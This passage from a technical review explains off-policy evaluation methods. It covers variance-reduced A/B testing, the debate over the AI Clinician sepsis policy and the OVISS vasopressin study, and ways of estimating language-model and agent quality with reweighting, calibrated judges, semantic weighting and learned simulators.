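This result is about noise, because the simulation drew the offline log and the live test from the same unchanging world, with exact propensities and every relevant action in the log. A real log is older than the live test and may have any of the problems that a live test guards against, such as a hidden confounder. The advantage also disappears when the two policies are very different, because the importance weights become too large. Konishi and colleagues' sample-size experiments used tests of 50 to 500 users. Companies with millions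 of users will see errors from noise mainly when the policies are almost equally good.

### Action probabilities inside a live test

Konishi and colleagues' remedy is to bring the shared records into the live test. They imagine a middle policy whose probability for each action is 2π_A π_B / (π_A + π_B). They estimate the difference between A and the middle policy from group A's records, and the difference between the middle policy and B from group B's. Both of these comparisons use shared data, and both involve policies that are fairly close together. The middle policy is only a device, since its probabilities needn't add up to 1, and it drops out of the final formula:

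V̂_A − V̂_B = (1/n) Σ r (π_A − π_B) / (π_A + π_B)

The sum covers both groups, and n is the size of each. In one simulation, this estimator needed 100 to 200 users to get the error rate down to 5%, while the usual comparison of averages needed 350 to 400.

For an evenly split test, this is the same estimator as Jeunen's, except that Jeunen also subtracts a baseline from the outcomes. Both give little weight to cases on which the policies agree, since these add noise but no information. The table shows the weights for 1,000 complaints in an evenly split test of the new rule against the current agent:

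| Complaint and action | Number | Weight in the usual analysis | Weight using action probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple, resolved | 570 | 2 or −2, depending on the group | 0.11 |
| Simple, escalated | 30 | −2 | −2 |
| Complex, resolved | 100 | −2 | −2 |
| Complex, escalated | 300 | 2 or −2, depending on the group | 0.67 |

Averaging the weighted outcomes gives 0.086 with both methods. The new method gives almost no weight to the 570 resolved simple complaints, which the usual analysis adds or subtracts at full weight. Even without a baseline, this lowers the standard error from 0.026 to 0.018.

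Jeunen proves that this kind of weighting can't increase the variance. If the two policies take an action with probabilities α and γ, the test takes it with probability π₀, and p is the first policy's share of traffic, then the average squared weight of that action's records falls by

αγ / (p (1 − p) π₀²)

This is never negative, and it is zero only if one of the policies never takes the action. If the two policies never take the same action, the analysis therefore reduces to the usual one.

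Sakhi and colleagues' motivating example is the extreme case, in which a policy is tested against an identical copy of itself. The true difference is zero, but the usual analysis of 1,000 complaints would have a standard error of 0.028. When the analysis uses the action probabilities, every weight is zero, so the estimate is zero in every test.

Sakhi and colleagues extend the idea to agents that take many actions per user, where the weights are products and can become very large. They limit the size of the weights in one group, which introduces a bias, and use the other group's records to correct it. This correction isn't possible with a log, which has no second group. They also have a version for systems whose action probabilities must be estimated.

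All of Jeunen's evidence comes from simulations, and he describes the size of the gains as only indicative. The method also requires the probability that each policy gives to the action taken, so the difficulties of scoring a language model's text apply here too.

The same mathematics changes how a company should divide its traffic. An even split is usually best when comparing averages. In one of Jeunen's simulations, the current policy chose a single safe action 95% of the time, and the new one spread half its choices over 100 actions. Sending 81% of the traffic to the new policy gave the most precise test, lowering the variance by 18%, but it would also have exposed many more people to an untried policy.

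In the support example, by contrast, the current agent already tries everything the new rule would do. If outcomes are equally noisy everywhere, the most precise design therefore gives the new rule no traffic and is just an off-policy evaluation of the current agent's log. The company would still have a good reason to send the new rule some real complaints, because only then would it find out whether the new software works and whether the human staff can keep up with the extra escalations.

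## Hospital records: evaluation without known action probabilities

Doctors don't record their probability of choosing each treatment, and hospitals can rarely run an untested policy on patients just to check an estimate. An analyst who has only patient records must therefore estimate those probabilities, and can't check a policy's estimated value against its true value. The best-studied case is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they vary widely in how much of each they give and when.

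### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) developed a treatment policy from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital, recorded in the public MIMIC-III database. The study divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm assigned each step to one of 750 states using 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. The 25 possible actions combined five levels of fluids with five levels of vasopressors. A patient scored 100 if alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

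The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another, left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and calculated the policy with the highest expected score. They estimated its value with self-normalised weighting. Because the policy recommends a single action in each state, any patient whose doctors departed from it even once would have received zero weight. The researchers therefore evaluated a softened version that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions.

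They built 500 such policies from different clusterings and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound. On a second database, with 79,073 admissions at 128 US hospitals, the chosen policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. It would have given vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%, and less fluid on average. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

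If a share m of patients die, the average score before discounting is 100 × (1 − 2m), so an estimate of 84.5 implies a mortality of about 8%, roughly half the 16.4% who died in hospital. The study also discounted outcomes by 1% per step, which would explain why the clinicians scored 56.9 rather than 67. With the same discount, a score of 84.5 would mean that almost nobody died.

### Very few patients match the policy

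Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues had already tested a similar policy on MIMIC-III in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). Their co-authors included Komorowski and two others from the AI Clinician team. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test data had received the recommended treatment at every step. Gottesman and colleagues call this number the effective sample size, but it counts every non-zero weight equally. The usual formula accounts for unequal weights, so it can't give a higher figure and would probably give a lower one.

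The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients throughout. A stay's weight is the product of the weights at each step, so a single disagreement reduces it to zero. If clinicians agreed with a policy half the time at each step, only about one 13-step stay in 8,000 would match it completely.

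Softening the policy, as the AI Clinician study did, keeps every patient in the calculation but weights them unequally. If doctors choose two actions equally often in some state, a patient who gets the recommended one has about 2,400 times the weight of an otherwise identical patient who gets the other.

With so few useful records, the estimators Gottesman and colleagues tried gave conflicting answers. Plain weighting produced values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A self-normalised doubly robust estimator favoured the learned policy, though not conclusively. Self-normalised weighting without a model seemed to favour never giving fluids or vasopressors. A purely model-based estimate put the learned policy at about 70, though a value of 50 would already have meant that every patient survived.

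### Why doing nothing can look good

When an analyst evaluates a policy of never treating, only untreated patients get any weight, and they are mostly the healthiest. Reweighting should correct for this by giving large weights to very ill patients who went untreated, but there are hardly any. Self-normalisation then spreads the missing weight over the healthy patients, just as it spread weight over simple complaints when the support agent never escalated complex ones.

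In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the AI Clinician study's own results showed this pattern. In most of its 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians. They argued that the same bias could inflate the AI Clinician's score. If a very ill patient dies despite standard treatment, the death lowers the clinicians' score but barely affects the score of a policy that recommended something else.

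They also built their own version from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug policy scores well because the method evaluates it only on the healthiest patients. They argued that this bias does not explain the AI Clinician's score, because a policy exploiting it would mostly recommend no drugs, while theirs recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. They added that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a small, unrepresentative group of patients. They described their own system as "nowhere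 near ready" for use as a medical device.

The objection to the re-creation is fair, and a single patient's chart proves little, but the other replies are weaker. Recommending more vasopressors shows that the policy doesn't amount to doing nothing, but the patients who happened to match it could still have been unusually likely to survive. A 5% chance of agreement gives some overlap for one decision but almost none for a sequence of 13.

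Overlap also depends on how the analyst groups patients. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) compared patients with a small set of typical cases. For two of these cases, the AI Clinician recommended moderate fluids with a low dose of vasopressors, a combination that doctors never gave to such patients. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) avoided off-policy evaluation of sepsis treatment, partly because a policy that withheld treatment from critical patients would score misleadingly well.

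The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations doesn't prove that the learned policy is good either. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both graphs had the same U shape as the learned policy's, with the lowest mortality where doses matched. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, and most of the recommended doses were small, so a large gap between the dose given and the dose recommended mainly indicates that the patient was very sick.

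### Estimating what doctors would have done

An analyst can estimate propensities by counting how often doctors chose each action in each state. Small errors in these estimates multiply over a hospital stay. If the true propensity is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.45 at each of 13 steps, the patient's importance weight is about four times too large. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey of the field, the quality of the final estimate depends critically on the propensity estimates.

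The AI Clinician study tested this by keeping its policy fixed and re-estimating the clinicians' behaviour with 500 different clusterings. The policy had a clear advantage, with its lower confidence bound above the clinicians' upper bound, in only 66.4% of these runs.

The propensities can also be wrong because doctors saw something the records omit. If doctors give a vasopressor mostly to patients who look worse at the bedside, the drug can appear to raise mortality even if it has no effect. Stored propensities would remove this bias, as they did in the support example, but hospital records don't include them.

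In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) advise readers of studies based on hospital records to ask whether the analysis had access to every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions. They conclude that records are most reliable for refining existing practice, because policies close to what doctors already do match the treatments of more patients in the records.

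### When to start vasopressin

A later study, OVISS, looked at a much narrower decision. Patients in septic shock usually get the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add a second, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a rule that decides each hour whether to start vasopressin. They trained it on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then evaluated it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the US.

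The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the outside patients, while their doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower median dose of norepinephrine (0.20 against 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute). With self-normalised weighting, the rule's estimated score was 31 points higher than the doctors', with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. The score combined survival with measures such as blood pressure. For the 628 California patients alone, the interval ran from −48 to 129.

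The researchers also compared hours when doctors' decisions matched the rule with hours when they didn't, using a regression weighted by estimated propensities. In the outside hospitals, matching the rule was associated with 19% lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

A single yes-or-no choice gives much better overlap than 25 actions, but doctors and the rule still rarely agreed on the exact hour of treatment. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and would also have received it under the rule, only 338 got it in the hour the rule recommended. If only exact matches counted, those 338 would have to represent all 8,884 outside patients whom the rule would have treated, about 26 patients each. The main article doesn't report an effective sample size.

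The data from outside hospitals strengthen the result by showing that it isn't peculiar to one hospital system's patients or habits. They are less useful for ruling out hidden confounding, because if doctors everywhere react to the same unrecorded signs, every database will have a similar bias. For example, the models did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control.

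Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor could explain the lower mortality if it had a risk ratio of 1.46 with both following the rule and dying. The same formula gives about 1.27 for the weaker end of the interval, an odds ratio of 0.91. Neither is a very strong association in patients this ill. The results were also no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted every part of the score equally.

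*ABC's of AI*, a guide for clinicians on reading such studies, advises caution because OVISS found a larger benefit than randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs suggest. Those trials had a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. OVISS's odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of roughly 0.9 when about 40% of patients die, so the gap is smaller than it looks. But the trials tested the drugs, not this rule for when to start one.

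A randomised trial can test the timing directly. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes such a trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and waiting until it reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. The trial could show whether earlier treatment helps on average, but not whether the OVISS rule picks the right hour for each patient. Both research teams announced plans to try their systems in hospitals, as *AI Clinician Can Aid Doctors in Treating Sepsis Patients* and HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reported.

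### Asking experts about treatments not given

Clinicians can also judge what would have happened under another treatment. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) studied how AI advice affects physicians. It used expert ratings of possible treatments and also estimated, from held-out patient records, how the AI's recommendations would compare with the clinicians' own choices. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) includes expert predictions, which it calls counterfactual annotations, in the estimate itself.

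Adding the predictions as extra records would distort the mix of patients. Suppose half of all patients survive and half die, whatever the treatment, so every policy has a survival rate of 0.5. If the data contain one patient of each kind and an expert annotates only the one who survives, the extra record makes two survivors and one death, and the estimate becomes 2/3.

Tang and Wiens instead split each record's single unit of weight between the action taken and the annotated alternatives. For a single decision, the estimate is

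V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ sᵢₐ · [π(a | xᵢ) / π₊(a | xᵢ)] · yᵢₐ

where yᵢₐ is the recorded outcome for the action taken and the expert's prediction for any other. The shares sᵢₐ add up to 1 within each record, and π₊(a | x) is the average share that action a gets among cases with context x. It replaces the propensity.

Suppose the support agent had never escalated a complex complaint, and experts predicted the result of escalating each of the 400. Suppose also that their predictions averaged 0.7, the correct value. With half of each record's weight on the prediction, π₊ is 0.5, and each complaint adds an average of 0.5 × (1 / 0.5) × 0.7 = 0.7. The 400 complaints together add 280 satisfied customers, which restores the correct estimate of 0.82.

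Biased predictions bias the estimate in proportion to their weight in it. If the experts' predictions were 0.1 too high, the estimate would be too high by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If the agent had escalated half of the complex complaints, and experts had annotated the missing action in every case, half of the information about escalation would come from real outcomes, and the same error would produce a bias of 0.02.

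If experts annotate every alternative and all actions get equal shares, sᵢₐ and π₊ cancel. The formula then needs no propensities, which is a great advantage with hospital records. But if a policy differs from normal practice, its score would come mostly from the experts' opinions. For a policy that recommends one action per state, each patient's recorded outcome counts only if the doctors' actions matched the policy throughout. Otherwise the estimate uses the prediction made at the first disagreement. In the test data that Gottesman and colleagues used, the estimate would rely on 25 recorded outcomes and 3,830 predictions.

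Over several steps, the expert also has to predict the result of giving a different treatment now and following the new policy afterwards. A doctor would more naturally imagine normal care afterwards. Tang and Wiens measured the effect of this in a sepsis simulator, where the value of a policy lies between −1 and 1:

| Annotations | Typical error | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.113 | 0.60 |
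| Correct on average | 0.013 | 0.995 |
| Assume normal care afterwards | 0.070 | 0.96 |
| Same, with a correction | 0.028 | 0.98 |

The correction estimates how much assuming normal care changes each prediction, using a model fitted to the log. A computer generated all the annotations, so the experiment doesn't show how accurately real doctors could make them.

Mandyam and Tang (2024) found in *CANDOR* that bad annotations can be worse than none. They recommend using annotations only to fit the outcome model of a doubly robust estimator, so that recorded outcomes can still correct the model's errors. That correction is weakest for treatments that doctors rarely gave, which are also the ones that most need annotations.

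Annotating thousands of records would take a lot of clinicians' time, so *APRIL* (2025) uses language models instead. They predict measurements such as later laboratory results, which a fixed formula converts into outcomes. On records from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, these annotations improved the estimates, particularly when the new policy differed greatly from the doctors' own.

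## Experiments on language models and their agents

Anyone with access to a language model can give it a logged prompt and read the response, whereas a hospital can't treat the same patient again to see how another drug would have worked. But the analyst usually lacks a trustworthy score for the new response, because expert ratings and real users' reactions are expensive to collect. Studies of text therefore often compare reweighting the scores of old responses with generating new responses and predicting their scores.

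### Five policies on the same prompts

Landesberg and Narayan tested both approaches on 4,961 opening messages from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. Five policies responded to every message. The logging policy was Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, with a standard prompt. The others were the same model and prompt with a different random seed, the same model with another prompt, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, and a policy designed to give confusing, low-quality responses.

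OpenAI's GPT-5 scored every response, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model, scored the same responses at about a sixteenth of the cost. The estimators used all of GPT-4.1 nano's scores but, in most runs, only a fraction of GPT-5's, sometimes as little as 5%. The table shows how often each estimator put two policies in the right order, averaged over 1,250 runs.

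| Estimator | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- |
| Self-normalised weighting | 38.3% |
| Weighting with stabilised weights | 47.1% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights, adjusted for length | 94.1% |
| New responses, raw judge scores | 90.9% |
| New responses, calibrated judge scores, adjusted for length | 94.4% |

Guessing would get 50%. Neither weighting method beat that, even though four of the ten pairs included the deliberately bad policy.

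Landesberg and Narayan call the use of new responses the direct method. Unlike in the earlier examples, the target policy has run on the logged prompts, so the analyst has to predict only the scores of existing responses and doesn't need overlap. The doubly robust estimator starts from the same new responses and adds a weighted correction from the old ones, but here the correction added mostly noise.

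### Why a high effective sample size didn't help

For the three policies that really differed from the logging policy, the raw weights gave an effective sample size below 1% of the log. The researchers then stabilised the weights by replacing each one with a value that rises or falls steadily with the judge's score, and choosing the mixture with the lowest variance. This raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95%, but the rankings were still no better than guesses.

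The weights had become nearly equal. An effective sample size of 95% means their standard deviation is only about 0.22 around an average of 1. With such weights, the estimate is close to the plain average of the logged outcomes whichever policy the analyst is evaluating. That would also explain why, when the researchers left out the deliberately bad policy, stabilised weighting had a typical error of only 0.025, about the same as the methods using new responses. The other policies seem to have been similar in quality, so giving them all the logging policy's score is fairly accurate but useless for choosing between them.

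Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower limit on the standard error, which they call the coverage-limited efficiency bound. Take a set of responses that are typical of the target policy. Let α be the share of the target policy's responses that fall in the set, and β the share of the logged responses that do. Then

standard error ≥ (σα / √(βn)) · √(1 + χ²)

Here σ is the smallest standard deviation of outcomes for any prompt and response in the set, and χ² measures how much the two policies' probability distributions differ within the set. If few logged responses are typical of the target policy, β is small and the limit is high.

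The researchers counted a response as typical if its average log-probability per token was within the range of the target policy's 90% most predictable responses, so α is 0.9. They estimated β at 19% for the larger model, 26% for the bad policy, 49% for the changed prompt and 80% for the exact copy. They advise against relying on logged responses alone when β is below 70%.

The bound applies to true importance weights. Stabilised weights can have lower variance, but the estimate may then not converge to the target policy's value.

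For the three policies that differed, the researchers calculated that limited coverage raises the standard error by a factor of 24 to 61. Nearly all of this increase must come from χ², because α/√β in the formula is only about 2.1 for the larger model and 1.3 for the changed prompt. A response's probability is a product over hundreds of tokens, so two responses can both look typical of a model even though one is millions of times more probable than the other. Reweighting can therefore fail even when β is above 70%.

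The exact copy's weights should all have been 1, giving an effective sample size of 100%, but the measured figure was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan computed the weights by feeding each finished response back through the models and reading off the probability of every token. These probabilities differed even though the two policies were identical, which they attribute to rounding and to variation in the provider's service. If the errors in the log-probabilities were roughly normal, a typical response's weight was wrong by a factor of about three.

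They found only one company hosting open models that reliably offered this calculation, and they report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer it for chat models. Their experiment can't separate the damage caused by wrong probabilities from that caused by poor coverage. But the result for the copy shows that recomputed probabilities can ruin a log even when the policy hasn't changed.

### Calibrating a cheap judge

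The raw judge scores ranked policies well but gave wrong estimates of their values. Over 50 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals around the average scores never contained the true value. A judge may score answers too high overall, or may give long answers higher scores regardless of quality.

Calibration uses responses that have both kinds of score to convert the judge's scores into estimates of trusted scores. Landesberg and Narayan use isotonic regression, which finds the closest fit that never falls as the judge's score rises. Suppose equal numbers of responses have judge scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and their trusted scores average 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. The fit replaces 0.7 and 0.6 with their average, giving 0.5, 0.65 and 0.65, which preserves the overall average. Calibration reduced the typical error from 0.083 to 0.022, and accounting for response length raised the share of correctly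 ordered pairs from 91.8% to 94.4%.

The calibrated method ordered 99% of pairs correctly with trusted scores for 5% of about 5,000 prompts. Scoring the responses of all five policies cost about $4. Having GPT-5 score everything would have cost $55.

A small set of trusted scores also makes the calibration uncertain. Confidence intervals computed without accounting for this uncertainty contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. The researchers raised that rate to about 95% by refitting the calibration on 2,000 resampled datasets and correcting each estimate with the average error on the trusted examples.

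Calibration learned from one policy may not be accurate for another. To check, the analyst collects perhaps 50 to 200 trusted scores for the new policy and tests whether the average prediction error is zero. The exact copy, the changed prompt and the larger model passed. The predictions for the deliberately bad policy were 0.31 too high, though it still ranked last. The test can miss errors that cancel out, such as predictions that are too high for one group of users and too low for another.

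The calibration also depends on how common good responses are. In a separate test with win-or-lose labels, the researchers calibrated on data with 30% wins when the true share was 51%, and the estimate was 0.14 too low.

All of these results measure agreement with GPT-5. They don't show how well the method would predict the opinions of real users, who may disagree with both models.

### Weighting by meaning instead of likelihood

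Trusted scores often exist only for an older model, because people rated its responses before the new one came out. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and co-authors proposed in 2023, combines a few trusted scores with many predictions:

V̂_PPI = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(z̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ [g(zᵢ) − ĝ(zᵢ)]

Here z̃ⱼ are the N new prompt-and-response pairs, zᵢ are the n labelled pairs, ĝ is the judge's score, and g is the trusted score. The second sum is the judge's average error on the labelled pairs. The correction is right only if the judge's average error is the same on the new pairs.

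Suppose a judge overrates the support agent's long replies by 0.10 and scores its short ones correctly. Half of the old agent's labelled replies were long, but all of the new agent's are, and the judge gives the new replies an average of 0.80. Subtracting the average error on the labelled replies, 0.05, gives an estimate of 0.75, but the true value is 0.70.

A doubly robust estimator would multiply each labelled error by an importance weight. With correct probabilities and overlap, this would give 0.70 on average, but these are the weights that did so badly on the Chatbot Arena prompts. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, replace them with weights based on similarity of meaning:

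V̂_OTROPE = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(z̃ⱼ) + Σᵢ wᵢ [g(zᵢ) − ĝ(zᵢ)]

The method embeds each prompt and response, then gives the labelled texts non-negative weights that sum to 1 and minimize the Wasserstein distance between the weighted labelled texts and the new ones.

Since nothing else restricts the weights, each new response's 1/N share goes to the labelled response most similar to it. In practice, Xiang and colleagues smooth this solution by spreading each share over several similar responses. In the example, the weight of the new long replies would go to old long replies, and the estimate would be 0.70. The calculation needs no token probabilities, so it also works for models that a company can access only through a provider's interface.

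Xiang and colleagues tested the method with human preferences from Chatbot Arena and from RewardBench 2, a collection of rated responses. They estimated how often people would prefer a policy's responses to those of a pool of opponents. The judge was a weighted combination of language models with fewer than 15 billion parameters each. The table shows the error in the estimated win rate, averaged over ten runs.

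| Policy evaluated | Prediction-powered inference | Doubly robust | OTROPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | 0.105 | 0.129 | 0.071 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4 | 0.086 | 0.088 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.075 | 0.065 | 0.010 |

For comparison, DeepSeek-V3.1, a judge with 671 billion parameters, had errors of 0.153 to 0.228 without correction. A further test, on the first policy in the table, had the small judges vote instead. The error was 0.066 with both the judges and the correction, 0.296 without the correction, and 0.258 without the judges.

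The advantage is less certain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the error had a standard deviation of 0.077 between runs. The doubly robust estimator was also at a disadvantage because token probabilities weren't available, so a classifier had to estimate its weights.

The method makes two main assumptions. The first is that the labelled responses cover every kind of meaning the new model expresses, which is easier than covering its exact words. The second is that the judge's error changes smoothly with the embedding, so that the judge makes similar mistakes on similar texts. Replies that promise refunds of $50 and $500 may have almost the same embedding, but a judge could be right about one and badly wrong about the other. Liu and colleagues give a similar warning about texts that differ only in a negation.

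The choice of embedding can greatly affect the error. When Xiang and colleagues replaced their embedding with word counts and combined the small judges by voting, the error for GPT-4 rose from 0.029 to 0.114, slightly worse than the doubly robust estimator's. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it fell from 0.013 to 0.007.

The theoretical guarantee also weakens as meaning varies in more ways. If the labelled texts effectively vary in five dimensions, halving that part of the error bound takes 32 times as many labels. The method covers single responses, and Xiang and colleagues leave conversations for future work.

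### When users choose the model

In all these tests, the researchers decided which model answered which prompts, but in everyday use people often choose the model themselves. Jin and Syrgkanis give the example of a reader who likes concise summaries, picks a model known for writing them and rates it more favourably.

Suppose one model writes short summaries and another writes detailed ones. Half of all readers like short summaries and half like detailed ones, and each reader scores a summary 0.9 if it suits them and 0.5 if it doesn't. If everyone picks the model that suits them, both models average 0.9 in the log. If the company then gives everyone the model that writes short summaries, its average falls to 0.7, because the readers' taste was a hidden confounder in the log.

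Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a small randomised experiment and regenerated outputs are together enough to find a model's true value. For a context x and a model a, the value is

q(x, a) = E[ r(x, M) ], averaged over the outputs M that model a produces for x

where r(x, m) is the average rating that output m gets in the experiment. The argument has four steps:

1. The experiment assigns models at random, so readers' tastes don't affect which model they get.
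2. The model sees only the prompt, so readers' tastes don't affect what it writes either.
3. The readers who rate a given output are therefore a typical mix, and their average rating is free of self-selection.
4. Regenerating the model's outputs shows how often it produces each one, so the analyst can average the ratings correctly.

In the example, half of the readers in the experiment would give a concise summary 0.9 and half would give it 0.5, so the average is 0.7, the correct value.

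The regenerated outputs must match what the model would write in live use, and the experiment must include similar outputs. Ratings must also mean the same thing everywhere, and the experiment's prompts must match the mix the company cares about.

Averaging each model's ratings in the experiment would also give its overall value. Separating outputs from ratings is more useful for choosing a model for a particular prompt, because ratings of similar texts from different models can help to estimate r.

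None of this requires the user log, which can only help to estimate r more precisely when the experiment is small. Jin and Syrgkanis tested this on 48 news articles with summaries from 20 models, using simulated logs in which users' tastes influenced the choice of model. They scored each method by its regret when recommending a model for each new article. With 20 randomised ratings, the regret was 0.0170 without a log and 0.0128 for the best method using a log of 2,000 records. With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128.

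With 2,000 records, however, a method that treated the log as fully reliable and ignored the confounding tied for the best result. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how much harm confounding can do.

Doubly robust corrections often increased the error. With 20 models, each randomised rating counts 20 times in its model's correction. The correction roughly doubled the error in the models' estimated values for the method that used only the experiment, from 0.084 to 0.161, but reduced it for the method that used only the log, from 0.048 to 0.039.

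In a second test, on software repairs, the log's usefulness depended on how the researchers defined a good outcome. One method used the log to learn which features of a repair to look at. It did slightly better than the alternatives when the score depended on qualities such as a repair's size and focus. When the score gave full weight to whether the repair fixed the bug, the method's regret was 0.04 higher than that of the best alternative.

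The proof covers only a single response from a model that keeps no memory of the user. In a conversation, step 2 fails because the user's messages affect what the model writes next. An impatient customer and a patient one could bring the same complaint to the same agent and end up with very different transcripts. Impatient customers would then give most of the ratings for transcripts full of curt messages. The company also couldn't regenerate the rest of a conversation without knowing how the customer would have replied.

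### Simulating an agent's environment

A learned simulator tries to supply those missing replies. The diffusion world model that Liu and colleagues published in 2026 turns each observation in a log into 64 numbers and learns to predict the next set. To evaluate an agent, it repeats these steps:

1. The agent reads a translation of the current numbers and chooses an action.
2. The simulator starts with random noise and gradually removes it over 50 rounds, which produces the numbers for the next observation.
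3. A small network predicts the outcome, and another predicts whether the episode is over.

The estimate is the average outcome of 32 or 64 simulated episodes of up to 30 steps each. For each comparison, the simulator learned from 256 to 744 logged episodes, none from the agent being evaluated.

Liu and colleagues also steer each simulated observation towards situations in which the agent's later actions are likely. They argue that with a perfect model of the log, this reproduces the agent's true episodes exactly. But their derivation leaves out the logging policy's probabilities, so the claim holds only in special cases, such as when that policy chooses uniformly. A real shopping website's response to a click doesn't depend on which agent will click next, so a perfect simulator shouldn't need steering. In one test, steering still improved the rankings considerably, perhaps because it compensated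 for errors in the simulator.

The four environments were question answering with document search, simulated science experiments, household tasks described in text, and online shopping. The importance weights for whole episodes, which compare the evaluated agents with the logging policies, spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The table shows how well each estimator ranked policies across six comparisons.

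| Estimator | Mean rank correlation | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Direct method | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | +0.10 | −0.21 |
| Self-normalised weighting | +0.48 | 0.00 |
| Diffusion world model | +0.82 | +0.67 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the positive figures for self-normalised weighting largely to ties caused by rounding, when weights became too small for the computer to represent.

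The simulator's result is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. Five of the six comparisons ranked only five policies, and the sixth ranked ten. For one household comparison, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.91 to 1.00. The intervals for the other five have lower bounds between 0.00 and 0.23.

The policies were also artificial. In five comparisons, they were versions of a single agent that took random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. The sixth pooled such versions of two agents. An estimator could score about 0.9 just by giving lower values to more random policies, without learning anything about the environment. Fitted Q evaluation did this at first, because its standard formula gives lower values as randomness increases. The researchers corrected for this by training a separate model for each level of randomness. A company usually has to choose between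 two competent agents, which is much harder.

The simulator's value estimates were far off. In one household comparison, the agent succeeded in 25% of real episodes and its fully random version in none, but the simulator's estimates were 0.79 and 0.78. The published correlations also use estimates averaged over five runs, while single runs in the same comparison gave correlations from −0.50 to 1.00.

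The weighting methods didn't get a fair test either. The logging models always output their most probable text, so their true propensities were 1 for that text and 0 for everything else. The researchers substituted the models' token probabilities, but no calculation could have made up for the lack of overlap.

The software also changed some of the model's actions before they reached the environment. In one episode, an agent asked to go to a garbage can where it was already standing. The software couldn't match this to a permitted command and sent the agent to a cabinet instead. The simulator learned from the executed action, but the importance weights used the model's probability of writing "go to cabinet 1" rather than the probability that the whole system would send the agent there.

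### Choosing a tool instead of writing a text

Reweighting is easier if the analyst evaluates a small decision that the agent makes before it writes. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) studied a health coach that seven students used with data from their wearable devices. At each turn, the coach could search the web, run code, send an email or use no tool, and write either a concise or a detailed reply. The evaluated action was one of these eight combinations, and the same language model wrote every reply.

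The students rated 280 turns. The log contained no propensities, so the researchers estimated them with a model of the coach's behavior. They capped weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of the weights, a very different situation from one where weights span 16 orders of magnitude.

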